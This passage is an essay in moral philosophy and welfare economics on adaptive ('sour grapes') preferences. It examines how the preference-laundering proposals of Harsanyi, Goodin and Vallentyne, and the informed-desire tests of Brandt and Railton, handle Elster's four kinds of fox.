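# Laundered and informed preferences as corrections for adaptive preferences

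## Why sour grapes are a problem for preference-based welfare

Philosophers and economists use "welfare" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person. In some theories, welfare depends on states of mind such as pleasure. In others, it depends on a list of goods, such as health and friendship, that benefit people whether or not they want them. According to the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer, whatever that is.

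If someone with few options stops wanting what she cannot have, most of her remaining preferences may be satisfied, and a preference-based theory of welfare then implies that she is doing well. Economists and philosophers have proposed correcting preferences before counting them. John Harsanyi and Robert Goodin would discard some preferences, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton would ask what a person would want after facing the facts, and James Griffin would count only desires that rest on an appreciation of their objects. Whether any of these corrections helps with the woman who wants little depends a good deal on how she came to want so little.

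### Preferences, welfare and utility

An economist may treat preferences only as evidence of welfare, reasoning that people usually know what is good for them. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes this view from the preference-satisfaction theory, which holds that satisfying a person's preferences is what makes that person better off. A preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, even if the person feels nothing.

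The idea has early modern roots. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that a man calls good whatever he desires. But Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, dates its rise to the early and middle twentieth century, especially among economists. A. C. Pigou still held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he measured those states by people's desires, and the desires by money. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and kept only the preferences. Heathwood explains that the theory appeals partly because it is hard to see how anyone could benefit from things that will never interest them. For the same reason, people who have given up wanting something are a problem for the theory, since they really are uninterested in it.

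Utilitarians hold that the best policy is the one that produces the most welfare in total. A utilitarian who accepts the preference-satisfaction theory therefore needs some way of adding up satisfied preferences, and how much adding is possible depends on what the numbers mean. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, calls a person's utility function ordinal if only its levels mean something, so that it records a ranking and no more. A fox that prefers grapes to blackberries and blackberries to nothing can have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or equally of 100, 2 and 1. A cardinal function also gives meaning to the gaps. One way to measure them, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out, is to look at gambles. If the fox would take a coin-flip between grapes and nothing over a certain helping of blackberries, then

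½U(grapes) + ½U(nothing) > U(blackberries),

which is the same as

U(grapes) − U(blackberries) > U(blackberries) − U(nothing).

The difference in utility between grapes and blackberries is larger than the difference between blackberries and nothing. To sum utilities across people, the utilitarian must also measure these differences in the same units for everyone.

### Elster's question

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (1982) uses the fable to object to every variety of utilitarianism. Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the standard of justice and social choice if the limits on choice have already shaped those wants. A utilitarian would count no loss when the fox goes without the grapes, because the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because it is convinced it will go without them,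 so the allocation has helped produce the preference that is supposed to justify it.

Elster calls such preferences adaptive, meaning that the feasible set (the options a person can actually obtain) has shaped them without the person intending it. Much of his chapter distinguishes adaptive preferences from similar phenomena.

In precommitment, by contrast, the preference comes before the restriction and causes it. Some people, for example, marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Manipulation requires a second party. Steven Lukes argued that the supreme exercise of power is to give others the desires one wants them to have, and rulers certainly benefit if their subjects want little. Elster replies that this benefit does not explain why the subjects want little. They adapt to escape constant frustration, which they would find intolerable.

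Wishful thinking also relieves frustration, but by changing what a person believes. Someone passed over for promotion may decide that his superiors fear his ability, which is a false belief. Or he may decide that the top job is not worth having, which is a change in what he values and so an adaptive preference. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. In the French version of the fable, the fox sees the grapes as too green, so it has a false belief about the grapes.

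Of the processes that resemble adaptation, deliberate character planning causes the most difficulty later. Stoics, Buddhists and followers of Spinoza have recommended that people train themselves to want what they can get. A person who does this acts on a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Adaptation, by contrast, happens without the person's awareness, through something more like a drive to reduce tension. Elster thinks the results often differ as well. Adaptation usually works by devaluing what is out of reach, while the planner tries to see more good in what is within reach. Adaptation also tends to go too far, leaving people meeker than their circumstances require.

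### Learning and resignation

Elster uses a case from the economist Amartya Sen to distinguish learning from adaptation. A farm labourer earns less than a factory worker but would rather stay in the countryside. Sen's point was that an initial reluctance to move need not be a lasting dislike. If the labourer moves and comes to prefer the city, he may have found out what city life is like, or he may simply have got used to it. The test is to send him back to the countryside. He will still prefer the city if he learned something, but his taste for the countryside will return if he only adapted. Elster admits that this test is imperfect, because addiction can be irreversible without involving any learning, and people can lose a learned preference without learning anything further.

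A utilitarian can account for learning by counting informed preferences instead of given ones and giving more weight to people who know both alternatives. A government could even arrange for citizens to try the alternatives before committing to one, although Elster suspects that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would be better informed when they chose but would have less character.

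Resignation does not fit this scheme, because if the labourer comes to prefer the city whenever he lives there and the countryside whenever he lives there, more experience will not uncover a settled preference. He will end up endorsing whichever place the planner chooses, so there is no point in asking him. Elster calls this a breakdown of utilitarianism, at least in its ordinal form. A cardinal utilitarian can still compare the labourer's satisfaction in the city, once he has city tastes, with his satisfaction in the countryside, once he has country tastes.

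### The Industrial Revolution

To test that move, Elster asks whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. Let *x* be pre-industrial society, *y* the industrial society that replaced it, and *z* a possible society with larger or more widely shared benefits from industry. Moving from *x* to *y* changes people's tastes. Elster gives only inequalities, so the figures below are invented to satisfy them. Each figure is the total utility of the whole population.

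| Illustrative totals | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pre-industrial tastes | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| By industrial tastes | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people live in the society they rank highest of the three. Afterwards they would hate to go back, since they now rate the old society at 3 and their present one at 6. But they rate the third society at 9, and their frustration at not having it leaves them less satisfied than they were at the start, when they rated their own society at 10.

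People with pre-industrial tastes prefer *x* to *y*, and people with industrial tastes prefer *y* to *x*. An ordinal utilitarian can't say which state is better, because an ordinal scale offers no way to compare a number in one row with a number in the other. A cardinal utilitarian can compare the utility of ten that people had in *x*, given their tastes there, with the utility of six that people have in *y*, given their tastes there, and so concludes that the Industrial Revolution was a mistake.

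This calculation requires more than utilitarians normally have to assume. Harsanyi points out that they can usually ignore where each person's scale has its zero, because only gains and losses matter to the sum. That holds when tastes are fixed, but not here, where they change. Adding 5 to every figure in the industrial row leaves all the gaps in that row the same, but *y* now scores 11 and beats *x*. Elster avoids this problem by stipulating that utilities are fully comparable. A utilitarian who cannot defend a common zero across the change in tastes has no verdict, just like the ordinalist.

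Better information does not obviously help either. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, finds a similar difficulty within a single life, even when the preferences are ideally rational and well informed. Paul, a struggling artist, rates being a successful banker with a banker's tastes at 0.3, on a scale from 0 for the worst life under consideration to 1 for the best. If he became that banker, he would rate the same life at 1. Using the artist's rating ignores the outlook Paul would have as a banker, but using the banker's rating instead ignores his present interest in what kind of person he becomes.

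Elster accepts the cardinal utilitarian's arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. If it were right, the smallest loss of welfare would always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy, by which he means, roughly, that people's wants are their own. People were content in *x* because they had adapted their wants to what they could get, and industrialisation freed them from that adaptation. Nobody thinks that governments should solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and Elster sees no reason to be happier when people tranquillise themselves. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who said of the cosy life before industry that it "was nevertheless not worthy of human beings". A utilitarian could agree that a little unsatisfied longing adds to happiness, and plan for the best amount. Elster argues that even more frustration than that may be worth bearing if people cannot have autonomy without it.

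How much this proves is debatable. Elster requires a theory of justice to guide choice in most important cases and to avoid strong conflict with moral intuitions. The ordinal utilitarian fails the first requirement and the cardinal utilitarian fails the second, but Elster concedes that the proper role of intuitions is not well understood, and a determined utilitarian could stand by *x*. He also allows that release from adaptive preferences may be bad for welfare. If so, people in *y* are worse off, and the example counts against maximising welfare more than against the preference-satisfaction theory of what welfare is. One could keep that theory and value autonomy separately. Anyone who suspects that the contented villagers were never doing so well needs a reason to discount their preferences when measuring their welfare, and a correction has to supply that reason.

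The same pattern appears in recent work on happiness surveys. Berggren (2026), in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, models people who adopt higher standards and then judge their lives by them, so each improvement satisfies them only briefly. Schools and other institutions that raise aspirations can then look harmful in the survey data even where they make lives better by a standard other than satisfaction.

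### False hopes and new wants

Elster himself points out a weakness in the Industrial Revolution argument, which is that frustration can come from expecting too much as well as from wanting more. *The American Soldier*, a study of the United States Army published in 1949, found more frustration over promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were good. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to inflated hopes. Elster's alternative explanation is that once promotion became frequent and followed general rules, soldiers stopped adapting to the lack of it and began to want it.

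The difference matters because a utilitarian who asks for informed preferences can reasonably ask for well-grounded beliefs too, and discount any misery that rests on false hopes. In the earlier illustrative figures, if false hopes lower *y* by 5 points, removing them raises *y* from 6 to 11, and the utilitarian can welcome the Industrial Revolution without appealing to autonomy. If they lower it by only 1 point, *y* rises to 7 and the objection stands.

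There is no simple way to find out which. Elster suggests that when few people rise in society, everyone expects to stay where they are, but once the number who rise passes some threshold, everyone expects to rise. People want a better position more when they believe they will get it, and wanting it strengthens that belief through wishful thinking. Elster gives the utilitarian two answers. One is that the acceptability of a moral theory should perhaps not depend on a fact of this kind. The other is that even people who know their chances are modest may be acutely dissatisfied. He is not fully confident of either, and writes that "there is a gap in my argument".

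### Four foxes

Elster's distinctions yield four versions of the fox. None of them can reach the grapes, and none of them wants any.

- The mistaken fox wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. If it believed the truth, it would want them.
- The inexperienced fox has never tasted a grape. One taste would change its mind, and it would go on wanting grapes after the vine was out of reach again.
- The resigned fox knows what grapes are like, and has come to rank them lower because they are out of reach. Lean a ladder against the vine and its appetite returns. Take the ladder away and the appetite goes.
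- The self-trained fox knows just as much. It noticed that its craving was making it miserable, and deliberately schooled itself out of it.

Elster thinks the preferences of the mistaken, inexperienced and resigned foxes need correcting, but those of the self-trained fox do not. He thinks character planning can raise welfare without reducing autonomy. Since outsiders can rarely watch a preference being formed, he tentatively proposes a test of the result: a change in the feasible set should never reverse a strict preference. For example, a fox that turns away from the grapes should not also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. Even the self-trained fox can fail this test. It passes if it used to prefer grapes to blackberries and is now indifferent between them, but if it now prefers blackberries, it fails, just as a resigned fox would.

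Others dispute these verdicts. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for its holder from the standpoint of one time and unobjectionable from that of another, so the resigned fox's preference may not always need correcting. David Zimmerman questions the verdict on the self-trained fox. He worries that Elster cannot distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which people whose options have shrunk drastically set out to get rid of the desires that now make them unhappy.

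Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thinks the verdicts on the two foxes are right but that Elster, who never defines autonomy, has no principled way to distinguish them. Adaptation cannot be faulty just because it is unconscious, since hunger and tiredness also produce desires that nobody plans. Second-order preferences do not guarantee autonomy either. A wife in a chauvinistic society, for example, may want to have only obedient desires because independence was never open to her. Colburn draws the line at covert influence, where the explanation of a preference would no longer hold if the person knew it. His example is a fox that calls the grapes sour but could not keep doing so if it knew that its only reason was that they were out of reach. This fits the mistaken fox better than the resigned one, which has no false belief to maintain. If the resigned fox could admit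 to itself why it ranks grapes lower, and still rank them lower, the influence would not be covert and Colburn's objection would not apply.

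## Removing preferences: Harsanyi and Goodin

John Harsanyi and Robert Goodin were worried about people who want the wrong things, such as sadists and racists, because a utilitarian seems bound to count their satisfactions along with everyone else's. They did not set out to help people who have adapted to want too little, but their remedies came to look useful for that problem too. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, list preferences that adjust to bad conditions alongside sadism among the problems that led writers either to give up on utility or to "launder" it. They add that nobody had yet proposed a systematic procedure for laundering.

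### Harsanyi's two steps

Harsanyi's 1977 essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* starts from the principle that what is good or bad for a person ultimately depends only on that person's own wants and preferences. He calls this preference autonomy. He accepts that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, but he can make sense of this only as a conflict between those wants and their own deeper preferences. He therefore distinguishes manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion, from true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a calm state of mind. In his view, only true preferences should count towards social utility, the total that a utilitarian tries to maximise.

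Harsanyi then also excludes true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Someone who knows all the facts and has thought carefully may still be a sadist. Harsanyi argues that a utilitarian's obligations to other people rest on goodwill and human sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. He holds that the sadist still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

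Excluding malicious preferences is hard to reconcile with preference autonomy. If the sadist's own preferences settle what is good for him, then hurting people is good for him, and leaving it out of the sum seems to overrule him. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, quotes T. M. Scanlon's reply that someone who excludes the preference can accept that satisfying it would be good for the sadist and deny only that society owes him the satisfaction. This reply makes Harsanyi consistent, but it also means that his exclusion of malice is not part of a theory of welfare. The sadist who gets his way is still better off, but the utilitarian does not count the gain. Anyone who suspects that a contented, deprived person is worse off than she thinks has to appeal to true preferences instead.

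Harsanyi also lacked a rule for deciding which preferences to exclude. In a footnote, he credits the German philosopher Leonard Nelson with the idea that only legitimate interests deserve respect. He regrets that Nelson gave no clear test of legitimacy, and leaves the problem for another occasion. Chang reports that by 1988 Harsanyi had accepted a much broader exclusion proposed by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin would count people's preferences about what they themselves enjoy and ignore their "external" preferences about what others should get, which removes altruism as well as malice. H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them.

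Dworkin's exclusion does correct for one kind of person who asks for too little. Suppose a mother goes hungry because she would rather her children ate. If a utilitarian ignores her preference about the children, her own hunger counts in full. Chang discusses a similar case, an ascetic who consumes little so that others can have more, and thinks it shows that Dworkin went too far, since a planner would then have a reason to push people into consuming more than they think right. Chang would ignore people's views about how others should live, but respect what they choose for their own lives on moral grounds. Dworkin's exclusion helps the mother because she is still hungry, but it can't help the foxes, who have lost their appetite for grapes or never had one.

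### The disco and the opera

Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, uses a numerical example to show the effect of excluding suspect satisfactions from the sum. Robert must play either disco or opera for Maria, who likes disco but not opera. Robert likes the two equally as music, but he also enjoys making Maria listen to something she dislikes.

| | Robert | Maria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
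| Disco, counting everything | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Opera, counting everything | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Disco, without suspect welfare | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Opera, without suspect welfare | 60 | 0 | 60 |

A utilitarian who counts everything has no reason to prefer disco. Without Robert's 60 units of spite, disco wins by 120 to 60.

Vallentyne then changes one detail by giving Maria a strong, meddlesome wish that Robert should listen to opera, which raises her full welfare under opera from 0 to 70. Both now do better with opera, Robert by 60 and Maria by 10. But these gains come from suspect sources, and without welfare from those sources the figures are the same as before. A utilitarian who ignores suspect welfare therefore has to impose disco on two people who would both rather have opera.

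The Pareto principle forbids this, because it requires society to prefer one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Chang illustrates the conflict with Sen's example of a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The lewd man wants to read it and the prude does not, so if we count only their preferences about their own reading, the lewd man should have it. But both men prefer that the prude read it, because the prude would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it, and the lewd man would give it up for the pleasure of shocking the prude.

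Chang proposes counting external preferences when everyone gains, and excluding them when satisfying them would make someone worse off. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell find it odd that a difference of two pennies to one person could then determine whether a principle of fairness applies. Chang replies that the pennies determine whether that person gains or loses, which is what fairness is about.

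Vallentyne proposes to discount suspect welfare by guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare. A utilitarian first finds the options that would be best if suspect welfare were ignored, then rules out any option that leaves someone worse off than every one of those would, counting all of that person's welfare, suspect or not. The best remaining option is the one with the highest total welfare, again including suspect welfare. In the first example this rules out opera, because Maria would get 0 instead of 60. In the second it permits opera, which has the higher total, 190 to 120. If Robert could also play jazz, giving him 50 and Maria 150, jazz would have the highest total, but it would be ruled out because Robert does better with disco.

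Chang points out that if we count suspect welfare at any fixed discount, say a tenth of its value, a large enough crowd of bigots could still outweigh a small enough minority. A floor avoids this problem because its effect doesn't depend on the size of the crowd.

But the floor depends on which options are available. Vallentyne imagines three ways of dividing money among people who care only about how far ahead they are of the poorest, a concern he treats as suspect. One division is equal, so it puts nobody ahead and sets everyone's floor at zero. While the equal division is available, the best choice leaves Sue poorest. If it is removed, Sue's floor rises and the best choice puts her ahead. Elster wanted an individual's strict preferences never to reverse when the available options change, and this corrected utilitarianism fails his test. Vallentyne thinks that is acceptable, because the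 sacrifice we can ask of someone may reasonably depend on the alternatives.

The Pareto principle defers to unanimous preferences even when they are adaptive. If everyone in Elster's pre-industrial society prefers it to the industrial one, the principle favours staying there. Chang avoids this problem by assuming that the preferences are already true in Harsanyi's sense. Whether adaptation matters then depends on whether a true preference can still be adaptive.

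### Goodin's filters

In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Goodin looks for the missing criterion within people's own preferences. Critics complain that utilitarians cannot distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from that of indulging a sadist, and conclude that people need rights. Goodin thinks this conclusion is premature. Economists usually reduce a person's preferences to a ranking, but utilitarians may also use the reasons behind the ranking and the person's other wants, since these too are facts about preferences.

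Goodin contrasts output filters with input filters. An output filter rules out certain policies whatever their utility, which is how most constitutional rights work. An input filter leaves the policies available but excludes certain preferences about them. Suppose a majority would enjoy seeing a minority humiliated. A right may stop the worst law from passing, but the majority's malice can still tip the choice among the remaining laws. Goodin also thinks that officials insult the minority by weighing such a preference, even if it doesn't change the outcome. And he doubts that anyone can say what rights should protect. Defining the private sphere as actions that affect nobody else leaves it empty, because every action affects somebody else, and defining it as actions that violate nobody's rights is circular.

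As a practical measure, Goodin proposes only that legislatures forbid racist arguments in debate, much as the House of Commons already forbids disrespectful use of the monarch's name. Members could still vote for racist laws. Goodin admits that this would be little more than a polite fiction, but thinks such gestures matter for people's self-respect.

### Five grounds for laundering

Goodin gives five grounds for disregarding a preference. One is that choices can misrepresent what people prefer. People choose without the facts, without foreseeing what they will want later, or without what he calls, citing Brandt, a "full and vivid awareness" of the alternatives. Some choose a worse outcome to avoid being responsible for it. Another ground is reciprocal forbearance, where people agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same.

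People also have explicit preferences about their preferences. A smoker who keeps trying to quit wishes she did not want cigarettes, and Goodin would count the wish and ignore the craving. He concedes that the strength of the wish cannot justify this, because the craving may be stronger. The justification has to rest on something else, such as her self-respect.

Other preferences about preferences are implicit. Goodin borrows Gerald Dworkin's case of a driver who knows the risks but refuses to wear a seat belt. Whatever the driver wants from life, he will need his health to get it, so his plans give officials a reason to disregard his dislike of the belt. Goodin tries a similar argument on the sadist. He argues that the sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society grants men greater dignity, so the sadist's pleasure depends on a public policy of respecting that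 dignity. But a sadist could want everyone else to respect human dignity and still want an exemption for himself.

Goodin's remaining ground for laundering preferences is the logic of adding them up in the first place, where he borrows Harsanyi's argument from sympathy. He accepts that more thorough laundering may need ideals from outside people's preferences.

He also claims that people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. One vote almost never settles an election, so self-interest gives people little reason to vote, and those who do vote lose little by voting on principle. Anthropologists who watched village meetings in Thailand found that people often voted on public works differently than they had said they would, and that community-minded considerations gained influence during the discussion. Voters also seem to reward politicians more for improvements in the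 national economy than for improvements in their own finances.

This is unlikely to help people whose preferences have adapted. In a public meeting, people keep quiet about what they want for themselves. Someone who has learned to want little for herself already has few such wishes, and public spirit gives her another reason not to mention them.

### The foxes again

Excluding malicious preferences doesn't affect any of the four foxes, since none of them wishes anyone harm. Other corrections easily help the mistaken fox. It would want the grapes if it knew they were sweet, so its true preference is for grapes, and Goodin can say that its choice misrepresents what it prefers.

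The case of the inexperienced fox requires a broader idea of what counts as a fact. Harsanyi provides one in his 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, where he renames true preferences "informed" preferences. A man who enjoys coffee every morning cannot conclude that he would choose it if he were informed, because he has not compared its taste with that of many other drinks. Observers can sometimes fill such gaps by looking at other people. If most people who are familiar with a good value it highly, someone who shows no interest in it would probably value it too with better information, unless something special prevents him from enjoying it. But the resigned fox already knows what grapes are like, so its indifference doesn't indicate that it lacks information, however much other foxes love them.

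The 1992 paper also has a section on "autonomous" desires, by which Harsanyi means desires that do not aim at pleasure, such as wanting one's team to win. He does not ask whether people formed them freely, which is Elster's concern. His category of spurious preferences is closer to Elster's concern. It includes compulsions, such as endless hand-washing, and preferences that rest on self-deception, as when people pretend to like something fashionable until they believe they do. Harsanyi could ignore a fox's professed indifference to grapes if the fox secretly still craved them, because it would be deceiving itself. But the resigned fox has really lost the craving, so its indifference does not rest on self-deception.

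Harsanyi's psychology explains fairly well how the fox lost its craving. He accepts the law of effect, which says that a drive grows stronger when acting on it brings satisfaction and weaker when acting on it brings frustration. He thinks this usually does people good. But a fox that keeps jumping and missing will want grapes less for this reason, and learning more facts will not restore the drive. Harsanyi says that once the facts are given, drives determine the direction of people's preferences, and he expects informed preferences to go on differing with people's experiences and social surroundings. His definition therefore allows adaptation to survive in an informed preference.

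Harsanyi might still appeal to a distinction he draws when discussing caviar. He says that someone with an untrained palate has an informed preference for eating caviar with a trained palate, but not for eating it now. Similarly, the resigned fox might prefer a life with both grapes and an appetite for them, which would give it a reason to want the ladder. But a fox that knows all the facts could also prefer to stay as it is.

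Laundering has a simpler problem. Vallentyne describes it as cleaning up the old parts of a person's preferences without adding new ones. This is enough for Robert, because his taste for music still counts once his spite is removed. But suppose the resigned fox is now indifferent between grapes and nothing, and a utilitarian disregards that indifference because of how it arose. The fox still prefers blackberries to nothing, but removing the indifference doesn't create a preference for grapes, so the utilitarian has no more reason to fetch grapes than before.

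Laundering works better when the person already has a competing preference, as the smoker does. The resigned fox might wish it still wanted grapes, and since Goodin would count the preferences people wish they had, its preference for grapes would count again. But second-order preferences may have adapted too, as they have in Colburn's example of the wife who wants to have only obedient desires. In her case, following them would only confirm the adaptation. The self-trained fox wanted to stop wanting grapes, so Goodin's rule leaves its preference unchanged, as Elster thinks it should.

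Implicit preferences help a little more. If the resigned fox wants to survive the winter and needs grapes to do so, its own aims give officials a reason to provide them. This could matter a good deal outside the fable, since a woman who no longer hopes for schooling or medical care for herself may still want to raise healthy children, and both would help her do so. But the argument justifies providing only what a person's remaining aims require, so it supports less help for people who have given up more.

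### Officials as judges

Goodin's best reply comes from another chapter of the 1995 book in which he reprinted the essay. He argues there that people are usually, but not always, the best judges of their own interests. They judge badly when the benefits lie far in the future, when probabilities are involved (because they assume "it will never happen to me"), and when their preferences are adaptive. In the last case, Goodin has in mind a weak-willed person who cannot bring himself to pursue something and then decides that it was never in his interest. Officials have no need to save face over his failure, so they may judge his interests better than he does.

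An official can be free of a person's bias and still not know what that person's interests are. Goodin points out that anyone who knows how much hiking matters to a man can see that he would benefit from open country. The official can also judge a weak-willed person's interests by the goals he set himself. But the official can judge the resigned fox's interests only by its former tastes or by what other foxes like. Someone who holds the preference-satisfaction theory has to explain why either should override what this fox prefers now. An official who says that grapes are good for foxes whether or not they want them has abandoned the theory.

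How paternalistic it is to disregard a preference also depends on the fox. Goodin notes that officials can disregard a demand without forcing anyone to do anything, and that voters can remove them if people do not come to approve of the results. This check works for the mistaken and inexperienced foxes, who will be glad of the grapes once they have tried them, but not for anyone like Elster's farm labourer, who would come to approve of whatever the planner decided. Officials are also not always as disinterested as Goodin supposes, since it is cheaper to provide for people who ask for less.

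Harsanyi is more cautious about coercion. He would allow it only to prevent utterly intolerable damage to the person or serious damage to others, although he thinks anyone may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink. Putting a ladder against the vine coerces no one and would bring back the resigned fox's appetite. But it might also bring back the craving that the self-trained fox worked to lose, and an official may be unable to tell the two foxes apart. The ladder also costs money that could go towards things people already want, so a utilitarian who counts only preferences still has to explain why it is worth buying for a fox that does not want grapes.

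## Testing desires against the facts: Brandt and Railton

Laundering could remove the resigned fox's indifference to grapes, but it could not supply a desire for them. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton proposed tests that might. Both tests are based on what a person would want after taking in the facts, which can include things the person does not want now. If the fox would want grapes after taking in the facts, a utilitarian has a reason to buy the ladder it needs to reach them.

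### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt hoped to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people would rationally desire, which psychologists could investigate. His test, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), applies to intrinsic desires, or desires for things for their own sake. Facts obviously affect other desires. For example, someone who wants a medicine only as a cure will stop wanting it after learning that it doesn't work. Brandt makes the bolder claim that facts can also change what people want for its own sake.

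Brandt calls the test cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person confronts a desire with relevant information by repeatedly picturing that information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. A fact is relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire. Brandt counts only the facts available at the time from science and public evidence, so the test does not require omniscience. But knowing a fact is not enough, because a drinker may know that a hangover will follow and still not think of it while drinking.

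The repetition matters because Brandt thinks people acquire many desires and aversions by association. A child knocked over by one large dog may come to fear that dog, and then all dogs. Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, describes the treatment as an attempt to undo such childhood associations, partly by training people to notice differences they had overlooked. The fear may fade in an adult who pictures harmless dogs whenever it arises. Brandt calls a desire or aversion irrational if it would fade under this treatment, and rational if it would survive or if the treatment would produce it.

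Real therapists do more than supply facts, but Brandt excludes the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because any of these could introduce someone else's values. This matters for people who have adapted to oppressive conditions. If a social worker's approval revived a woman's wish for schooling, it would be hard to tell whether she wanted the schooling or the approval. Sennett objects that Brandt has no right to isolate the cognitive parts of therapies that also use other methods.

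Brandt describes four sources of mistaken desire. A desire may depend on a false belief. It may come from culture, when children pick up other people's attitudes to things they have never dealt with themselves. It may rest on a generalisation from untypical examples, as the fear of all dogs does. And early deprivation may exaggerate a desire, so that someone who grew up poor never feels he has enough money.

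The mistaken fox is a plain case of false belief. A fox that tried one unripe grape and gave up on the rest has generalised from an untypical example. Early deprivation, as Brandt describes it, doesn't cover adaptation, because it makes people want too much of what they lacked, whereas Elster's deprived people want too little of it.

Cultural transmission comes closer. Where girls do not go to school, a mother who has adapted to this may pass her distaste for schooling on to her daughter. The daughter's distaste comes from her mother's attitude rather than from anything about schools, so it should weaken when she pictures school life accurately. The mother is a harder case because her distaste grew out of real experience of being unable to go to school.

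### Railton's informed adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels miserable abroad and craves milk. Lonnie is homesick and, without knowing it, dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, but clear liquids would soon help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie and his surroundings and reasons faultlessly about means to ends. Lonnie-Plus knows how distasteful Lonnie finds clear liquids and what will happen if he goes without them. In Lonnie's place, Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear liquids, so they are good for Lonnie.

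Railton gives the same account in *Facts and Values*, also from 1986. He defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning (quoted in Shemmer 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*).

Brandt's test involves only one self, whose desires the treatment may change. Railton separates the self who has the information from the self whose good is in question, because their interests can differ. Lonnie-Plus presumably wants no more information for himself, since he already has it all, but he might want Lonnie to want some. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That joy doesn't make difficult mathematics good for the labourer. Railton's informed self can take into account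 both this difference and the drawbacks, for the actual person, of having a given desire.

Railton thinks that people's interests help to explain what happens to them. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear liquids and recovers, while Lonnie stays listless. Lonnie then happens to drink some 7-Up and feels better, and over several trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill. Trial and error has brought his wants closer to his interests, although he may never understand why. Railton admits that this process often fails. People can live a normal life without recognising some of their most basic interests, and members of a mistreated group may feel no frustration because their upbringing has kept their wants from reflecting their interests.

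So Railton does not regard contentment as proof that people are doing well, but the learning he describes looks uncomfortably like adaptation. Through trial and error, he writes, people keep wants that are "satisfiable" and lead to satisfactory results. As with Harsanyi's law of effect, repeated failure could extinguish the fox's desire for grapes just as illness extinguished Lonnie's desire for milk, even though milk was bad for Lonnie and the grapes are only out of reach.

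### Giving the foxes the facts

Both tests correct the mistaken fox's opinion of grapes. The fox in Brandt's test would dwell on their sweetness until its dislike faded, and Railton's informed fox would never have thought them sour. The inexperienced fox needs to know what grapes taste like, which it cannot learn from facts about sugar. Railton gives the informed fox unlimited powers of imagination, so it can know the taste without eating one. Brandt's test has more difficulty with this case because it relies on available information, and a fox that has never eaten a grape may be unable to imagine one vividly enough. The difficulty disappears if the test can include tasting a grape.

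The resigned fox already knows how grapes taste, so to correct its preference, Brandt and Railton have to find some other fact that it has failed to face. It may have stopped thinking about how good grapes were, and it may never have noticed that its opinion of them fell only after it failed to reach them. Piper reads Brandt as requiring people to examine the cognitive origins of their tendencies to act. A fox that did this, and kept in mind that the grapes had not changed, might struggle to maintain its low opinion of them.

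Brandt's treatment might also leave the fox's preference unchanged. It works best on associations that misrepresent the world, as the fear of all dogs does. The resigned fox associates grapes with failure, and this association is accurate, since the fox has failed every time it jumped. The fox also has to picture how high the vine is, and dwelling on that could deepen its resignation. Finally, the fox can accept the whole history of its preference and still keep it, just as a man can know that he likes porridge only because his family could afford nothing else, and go on liking it.

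Brandt would then have to call the fox's indifference rational. He accepts this result for desires that people learned so firmly in childhood that nothing will extinguish them. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends, and who still wants to drink with all the facts in view, would then have a rational desire to drink. Sennett suggests calling desires irrational if the treatment would change them, rational if it would create or strengthen them, and non-rational if it would have no effect. "Non-rational" seems a fair description of the resigned fox's indifference, but it doesn't tell a utilitarian whether to count it. On Brandt's own definitions, the more deeply people have resigned themselves, the more likely their resignation is to count as rational.

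Henry Sidgwick, an earlier defender of this kind of theory, defined the desirable as what someone with a perfect forecast would desire "if it were judged attainable by voluntary action" (quoted in Sobel 2009, *Subjectivism and Idealization*). The resigned fox would want the grapes again if it judged them attainable, but that judgment would be false, since there is no ladder. Sidgwick's clause therefore corrects the adaptation by removing a fact from the fox's knowledge, whereas Brandt and Railton both rely on adding facts.

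### Advice for a fox without a ladder

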